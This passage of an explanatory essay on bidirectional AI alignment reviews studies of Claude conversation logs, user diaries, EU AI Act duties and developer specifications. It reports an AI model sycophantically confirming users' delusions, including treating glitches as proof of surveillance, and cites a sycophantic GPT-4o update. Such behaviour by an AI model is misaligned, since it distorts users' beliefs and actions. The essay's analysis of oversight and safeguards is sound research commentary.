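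A transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Confirming a delusion, for example, counted as severe potential to distort beliefs. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human rater's, which is a lenient standard when there are only four levels.

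| What the model looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
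| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The usual mechanism was sycophantic validation, which users typically asked for and then built on. Outright fabrication was rare. In one group of severe cases, Claude treated ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof of organized surveillance. In another, people sent Claude-drafted messages to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

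Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer who trained on these ratings would risk repeating OpenAI's mistake. Such conversations also became more common during the year, although this may be because the mix of people who left ratings changed.

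None of this proves that Claude altered anyone's beliefs. Someone who already suspected surveillance may have been looking for agreement and would have kept the suspicion without it. The ratings have a similar weakness, because people who seek agreement may readily give a thumbs-up whatever the reply says. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues partly address this problem because they randomly assigned who got a supportive reply. The logs add evidence that such replies occur outside the laboratory, at least occasionally in extreme forms.

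The true rates could be higher or lower. Many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot, so the researchers consider their figures for actual harm probably a lower bound. Claude can also misjudge the conversations it labels. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude's summaries of groups of conversations sometimes "assume the worst", and that it will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires one. The ratings in the table allowed the answer "none", so the warning applies more to the vivid summaries than to the percentages.

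In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups each design a study of about 250,000 Claude conversations (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, Anthropic, 2026). A Stanford University lab found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks (those that affect others or are hard to undo). In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. People usually adapted Claude's output before using it, but they varied in how much of it they understood.

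The outside groups could publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic, but they depended on Claude to label the conversations, which they could not read. Anthropic withheld one set of results from a group at Oxford because it suspected that a badly worded question had made the categories misleading. Replication by outsiders is valuable, but it would be stronger if they could check the labels.

### What users notice and what they ask for

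Logs also don't show what users think but do not type. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people who used language models as research assistants to keep a "misalignment diary". For two weeks, they noted moments when a response did not fit the situation, what they had been trying to do, and how they reacted. In four workshops of about three hours each, they then discussed which of their values had been at risk and designed ways for users to respond.

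The participants mostly experienced misalignment when the model gave an unexpected response, failed at the task or behaved in a way that seemed socially wrong. They rarely experienced it as a breach of an ethical principle, and they connected these incidents to values such as research integrity and sustainability only in discussion. A system that learned from the immediate complaint might therefore fix the task without ever discovering the value behind the complaint.

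Their designs included sliders for adjusting a model's behaviour and maps for understanding it. Some participants also wanted to be able to deliberately refuse to use the model, to protect what they cared about. Refusal can be a sensible result of understanding a system well, but developers who learn only from conversations will not see it.

Arzberger and colleagues recruited the participants through their own academic networks and asked them to look out for misalignment, so the diaries cannot show how common it is. They also cannot show its cause, because nobody tried the same request with a different system or a better-informed user. A more basic limitation is that people can record only what they notice, and most of the people who used the slanted writing assistants in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues did not notice the slant.

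Chen, Tielman and colleagues, also at Delft University of Technology, proposed in 2023 that users and systems sort out such problems through alignment dialogues. In their example, a user named John complains about the schedule his exercise program has set. The program asks whether he has lost his motivation. He says he only wants more variety, and asks it to add swimming and make its suggestions more random.

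The program can explain itself in the same conversation, for instance by linking a suggestion to one of John's goals instead of to patterns in his data. This can correct John's understanding of the program as well as the program's model of him. Chen and colleagues also hope that open discussion will make manipulation less likely than it is when a system silently infers what motivates people. But a persuasive system could manipulate someone in conversation too.

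To see how people might react, the researchers showed focus groups several cases of misalignment, each with a matching dialogue. They used the responses to describe how such dialogues affect people and to suggest designs. Because participants reacted to prepared scenarios, their comments cannot establish whether a dialogue would improve a real program's estimates or anyone's exercise habits. In a 2026 doctoral thesis, Chen found that questions about values often upset people, so it may be easier to ask them when the user has raised a problem, as John did, than to ask everyone at the start.

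Another way to reduce misunderstanding would be to build systems that reason as their users do. In *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people in the United States about three imaginary kinds of AI, all equally accurate. The first could not explain its decisions. The second explained them accurately, but its reasoning could feel foreign. The third also explained them accurately and reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person".

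Of the respondents, 86.6% said they could imagine at least one situation in which they would prefer the human-like system. Their choices in each of 16 areas are more informative. A statistically significant majority chose the human-like system in only five, including moral dilemmas, bail decisions and military targeting. People were least likely to have a preference when the task was forecasting the weather or scheduling meetings.

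The wording probably favored the human-like system, because few people would choose a "foreign" adviser over a "thoughtful, informed" one. It also described good human reasoning in general, not the respondent's own. On a further question that came closer to the respondent's own reasoning, more than a quarter considered it essential that an AI driving a car or allocating donated kidneys decide as they would with enough time and information.

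These are stated preferences about systems that nobody had used, and the assumption of equal accuracy meant that familiar reasoning had no drawback. In practice, familiar reasoning could make errors harder to catch. Suppose a system and its user are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 1% of cases, so the user is right in 90% of the cases where the system is wrong. If they reason identically, they are wrong in the same cases, and the user catches none of the system's errors. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a different approach can detect errors that people miss.

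### Why knowledge of one model may not fit another

What users need to know also depends on the model. For example, models may differ in how often they guess, rather than respond "I don't know", when they cannot answer a factual question correctly.

If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on a share g of the rest, the proportion of its answers that are wrong is

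(1 − a)g / (a + (1 − a)g)

Two hypothetical models each know the answer to half the questions they are asked. One guesses on 60% of the rest, so about 38% of its answers are wrong. The other guesses on only 10% of the rest, so about 9% of its answers are wrong, but it declines to answer 45% of the questions.

Users of these two models need different habits. A definite answer from the model that guesses is weak evidence that the answer is correct, so users have to check it. They can rely on most definite answers from the cautious model, but have to look elsewhere when it declines to answer. Someone who switched from the cautious model to the one that guesses and kept trusting every definite answer would accept many errors. An update to a familiar model can cause the same problem.

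Researchers could not measure this harm just by comparing the users of two real models, because people who choose different models probably also differ in what they ask and how carefully they check.

Useful habits can differ even between one company's products. Anthropic's *Getting good at Claude*, which draws on more than 50,000 conversations, reports that people who refine the chatbot's answers over several turns also tend to show other good habits. Among users of the company's agents, stating the goal clearly before the agent starts is the habit that goes with the others.

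### Whether experience teaches users enough

If each product needs its own lessons, people might learn best just by using it. Some data in Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) seems to support this. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points between people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 after also adjusting for the model, the country and the type of use.

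But the people who remain after six months are not a random sample of new users. Suppose half of all new users already write clear instructions and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 60% of the time, for an average of 70%. If 75% of the first half and 25% of the second are still using the system six months later, their average is 75%, five points higher, even though nobody has learned anything. Researchers could remove this effect by following the same people from their first day, but not by comparing people on the same task. Anthropic mentions the problem and hopes to separate the explanations as it collects more data.

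The success ratings also don't measure whether users relied on the AI appropriately. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and a user who accepts a convincing wrong answer can look as satisfied as one who accepts a right answer.

For its *AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic had Claude check 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 user behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or questioning Claude's reasoning. When Claude produced something like a document or a program, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than in other conversations, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. A polished result may discourage scrutiny, or these users may have checked it outside the conversation, for example by running the program.

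Users who refined Claude's answers were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning at some point as those who did not. Anthropic advises people to keep the conversation going, but any behaviour is more likely to appear in a longer conversation. If every user had a 2% chance of questioning Claude's reasoning in each message, users would question it in 4% of conversations with two messages and 22% of those with twelve, which is more than a fivefold difference between equally critical users.

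The later analysis of more than 50,000 conversations addresses experience more directly. Anthropic found that people became better at directing Claude the longer they used it, giving more examples and specifying the style they wanted, but their tendency to evaluate its answers "doesn't grow with tenure". The company concludes that critical evaluation has to be taught. It gives no figures for either trend and acknowledges that its measures miss checks that users make without typing anything.

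Experienced users of agents look more careful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, it asks for approval before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

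Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the two trends are partly linked, because someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing the next one and has less need to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise without users becoming more attentive. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and the default settings encourage newcomers to approve each step.

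The same data provides some evidence that users and the agent inform each other. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). The agent also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It is unknown whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

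Repetition can make people less careful, too. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company argues there for replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. But Anthropic also ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, planting one dangerous command in each session. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the decline matters more than the exact rates.

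The field evidence largely agrees with the experiments on how people judge and check AI replies. People reward replies that take their side, and learning to direct a system does not reliably make them better at catching its mistakes. Short laboratory lessons about AI had a similar limitation. The clearest difference is that experienced programmers may supervise their agents more actively than most laboratory participants did.

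Their work could explain this. A crash or failed test reveals a mistake quickly, whatever the user believes. Anthropic makes a similar point, and suggests that trust in agents could develop more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking may take significant effort. Experience probably teaches people most about the failures they can see. When a chatbot confirms a false suspicion, there is no visible error, and most of the people in the 1.5 million conversations who had adopted such beliefs showed no sign of regret.

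Experience can also mislead users. Summer Yue's agent succeeded with a small inbox, which led her to mistakenly trust it with a large one.

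## What laws and developers require of systems and users

If people do not reliably learn from experience when to doubt an AI system, governments could require someone to teach them. A government that fully accepted the bidirectional view would go further and make both value learning and user education conditions of interactive use. The European Union's AI Act contains no such rule, and neither do the documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set out how their models should behave. The Act imposes several duties concerning people's understanding of AI, mainly at work, and almost none concerning their values. The developers' documents generally focus more on people's values than on their understanding of AI.

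### Literacy, information and oversight in the EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act fall on providers, which develop AI systems and market them under their own names, and on deployers, which use those systems, as a bank or hospital might. The definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, 2026).

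Article 4, on AI literacy, applies whatever the level of risk. From February 2025, it required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others operating AI on their behalf, had sufficient AI literacy. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty. Organizations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still consider what their staff already know, where the system will be used and whom it will affect.

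The European Union explained that a strict duty did not suit every organization and especially burdened smaller companies. In exchange, the European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

Neither version of Article 4 requires anyone to measure whether staff accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. In experiments, general lessons about AI often failed to improve how people relied on it, so an employer could probably have met even the stricter duty without making its staff better at catching errors. But requiring "a sufficient level" let regulators ask about a result, and now they can ask only what the employer did.

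Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or form part of a medical device. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and known circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or make it dangerous. This resembles the kind of lesson with the best experimental support, which shows people where a particular system fails. However, the instructions go to the deployer, and the employee who uses the system may never read them.

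Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
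- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that deployers must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The item on automation bias sets a weak target, because people can read about a system's limitations and still rely on it too much, as the Estonian students did. The powers to override and stop a system are stronger, but an overseer has to notice a problem before using them.

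Together, these articles come closest in the Act to a joint condition. The provider must build a system that people can oversee, the deployer must find people able to oversee it, and neither can comply on the other's behalf. But people may be able to oversee a system that has learned nothing about what they value.

### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were not ready. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring had been due to start in August 2026.

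| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | Since 2 February 2025 |
| AI literacy, in its weaker form (Article 4) | Since 27 July 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Instructions, oversight and competent overseers for uses such as hiring (Articles 13, 14 and 26) | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

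Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, stresses that the Omnibus did not suspend duties that already applied. The Omnibus gave companies whose existing systems generate synthetic content until 2 December 2026 to start marking it. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, notes that this delay did not cover systems that interact directly with people.

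The high-risk duties that take effect in December 2027 will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after that date. Existing systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A provider could therefore keep selling an unchanged hiring tool to private employers without the instructions that Article 13 requires.

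The gap is widest for consumers. If Matt Robb had been selling his keyboard privately in the EU, he would have been neither a deployer nor a member of Meta's staff, so Article 4 would not have required anyone to make sure he was AI literate. Articles 13 and 14 would not have applied either, because selling a keyboard is not a high-risk use. Article 50 would have entitled people to know that Muse was an AI system, but that might have been more useful to the buyer exchanging messages with it than to Robb, who already knew.

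### Why the Act has little to do with users' values

No article of the EU AI Act requires an AI system to learn what its user values. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and a high-risk system's compliance depends partly on its "intended purpose", which the provider chooses. A system can fulfil that purpose and respect everyone's rights while misjudging what its user wants.

Article 5 comes closest to addressing bidirectional alignment. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban limits what a system may do with a model of its user's values, but it doesn't require the model to be accurate. The threshold is also high, so a writing assistant that shifted its users' opinions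 slightly, as in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, might well fall below it.

European data protection law, which the Omnibus left in place, is more directly relevant to value learning. It defines profiling to include automated predictions about a person's preferences and interests, so an assistant's model of an identifiable user's values will usually count. The company then needs a legal basis for processing the data, and the user can ask to see it. European law treats knowledge of a user's values mainly as a risk to control, while in the bidirectional view it is also risky for a system to know too little about them.

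### What developers expect of their models

Developers say more about values. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describe how each company wants its models to behave. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft of a similar document, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft covers Microsoft's own MAI models, and the company invited public comment on it in *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

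| Document | What the model should work out about the user | What the model should tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | The intent behind an instruction, using context and the user's history | How uncertain it is, and the side effects of its actions |
| Constitution | Immediate wishes, deeper goals, unstated standards and long-term wellbeing | What it cannot help with, and that it is an AI if someone sincerely asks |
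| Draft code | The user's preferences, within limits set by the code and by the business deploying the model | Operations with lasting effects, before it carries them out |

In the April version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by how easily others can override them. A model can set aside those at the lowest level, called guidelines, without an explicit request. For example, if a user asks it to talk like a realistic pirate, it may infer that swearing is fine. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at this level, to give users more control and avoid paternalism. But the model will sometimes infer permission that the user never meant to give. A wrong guess about swearing does little harm, but an agent that reasoned the same way about an address in a form could repeat Muse's mistake.

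Later in 2025 OpenAI added a rule that an agent working independently should share with its user a clear understanding of which tasks the agent may take on, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. This rule comes closer to a bidirectional condition than anything else in the three documents, because it calls for both parties to understand the same thing. But it is an instruction to the model, which cannot reliably check what the user has understood.

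Anthropic's constitution sets the most ambitious goal for value learning. Claude should distinguish what people ask for from what they are trying to achieve, while respecting their right to make their own decisions. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to improve probably does. Claude has to guess what a person would endorse, and there may be no single answer, as with Alice's diet.

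Microsoft's draft puts more weight on control. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the code comes first, the policies of the businesses that deploy the models second, and users' preferences third. Models must never resist correction or shutdown. An agent working by itself has an agreed stopping point and needs new authorization to continue past it. Text an agent finds in files, on websites or in messages from other AI systems has no authority over it by default. If a model can finish a task only by seriously violating the code, it must fail the task.

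These requirements do not guarantee how a model will behave. *SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour. It gives the example of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, released when the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. When Microsoft published its draft code, it was not yet using the code to train models. Hennis advises companies to treat the code as evidence of what Microsoft intends, and to test whether the models follow it.

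The documents also don't require users to do anything before they start using the models. Anyone can read them, so they are a form of user education, but few people will read 37 pages before having an agent do something like buy a train ticket. So these companies try to make their models understand users, but mostly let users decide whether to learn how the models behave.

### The dispute over responsibility

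One argument for expecting more of users starts from their right to choose their own goals. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that AI should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The researchers recognize that this could become paternalistic, so they propose that users, individually or as communities, decide what the system should aim for. They contrast "consented guidance", in which people authorize a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals.

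Consent to being steered by an assistant seems to require some user education, because people who do not know that it will steer them, or towards what, have not really authorized it. On this argument, an uninformed user is a safety problem even when the system's value model is accurate, because the system may act on that model in ways the user never agreed to.

The argument supports only limited user education. Patients can consent to an operation without knowing how to perform it, if they understand its purpose and risks. Similarly, users need to know what an agent may do on their behalf and how to stop it, but they may not need to know how a language model predicts words. This fits the experiments in which learning how a system worked did little to help people catch its mistakes.

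Safety engineers have a more basic objection, because they rank safeguards by how little each depends on people behaving as they should. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health puts removing the hazard first, then replacing it with something less dangerous, then isolating people from it. Training comes fourth, ahead only of protective equipment. A guard on a saw works for every operator on every shift, whereas training has to reach each new operator and can fail when people are tired or rushed. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, became less vigilant as they received more permission requests. Article 9 of the AI Act follows a similar order. Providers of high-risk systems must first reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks that remain, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

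Training users can also shift blame onto them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it. A company that has shown its users a warning can argue that they knew the risk. Businesses already divide responsibility in writing. Microsoft's draft makes those who deploy its models responsible for using them appropriately, and the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes new internal rules that separate the duties of developers from those of deployers.

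Dividing duties is reasonable when each party can carry out its share. The danger is that a duty will fall on whoever is least able to refuse it, usually the consumer. This is an objection to using education as a legal defence, not to educating users, and lawmakers could rule out that defence by holding companies liable for unsafe defaults whatever their users had read.

Defenders of user education can also reply that designers cannot remove a hazard that depends on a goal only the user knows. Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon on 12 June. One ticket costs €120 and arrives at three in the afternoon, and another costs €210 and arrives at ten in the morning. The cheaper ticket would save her €90 if she is going for a weekend break, but it would make her miss a wedding at noon. Both tickets match her request and her budget, so no general rule about safe purchases can identify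 the right one.

This reply refutes the view that design can do everything without the user. It does less to show that the user must understand the agent, because the agent could ask when she needs to arrive, and she could answer without knowing how it works. Her understanding matters when the agent doesn't ask. If she knows that it buys the cheapest ticket matching her request, she will probably mention the wedding herself.

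### Safeguards for an agent that can spend money

Suppose the same agent also buys her groceries and household goods with a card she has given it. The table sorts some possible safeguards by direction of alignment.

| Safeguard | Direction | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks when she needs to arrive | Value learning | It does not realize that the time matters |
| The agent remembers that she avoids non-refundable tickets | Value learning | Her priorities change |
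| Before first use, she learns that it buys the cheapest match without asking | User education | She forgets, or an update changes what it does |
| Before paying, it shows her the arrival time and refund terms, and she can correct it | Both | She approves out of habit |
| The card has a limit of €300 a month | Neither | The wrong ticket costs less than €300 |
| The agent ignores instructions it finds on websites | Neither | A disguised instruction gets through |

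The approval screen supports alignment in both directions because it shows the user what the agent is about to do, and her corrections show the agent what she wants. If it appeared for every purchase, she would soon stop reading it and it would lose much of its value. Asking her a question, like checking an output, is worthwhile only if the expected loss it could prevent outweighs the effort it takes.

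If there is a 20% chance that the €120 ticket is wrong, the expected loss is at least €24, which easily justifies a question that takes 50 cents' worth of her attention. A 5% chance of buying the wrong €6 washing powder is an expected loss of only 30 cents, so the agent should buy it without asking.

Price is a poor guide to some losses, though. A pregnancy test costs about as much as washing powder, but if the order confirmation goes to an account she shares with her family, it could reveal something she wanted to keep private. A spending limit would not prevent this, and a refund would not undo it. To avoid it, the agent has to learn that she cares who sees such purchases, or she has to know that it sends confirmations to the shared account. A designer could make confirmations private by default, but that would inconvenience families who use the shared account to track their spending.

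For ordinary financial losses, the card's spending limit may protect users more than either direction of alignment does, and the company could set a low limit by default to protect people who never open the settings. Value learning and user education matter most for losses that money cannot repair, such as a missed wedding or a disclosed secret. The company could be responsible for the limits, the defaults and the questions the agent ought to ask, and the user for answering those questions truthfully. If the agent never asked about the wedding, blaming the user for not mentioning it would be fair only if the company had made clear that the agent might not ask.
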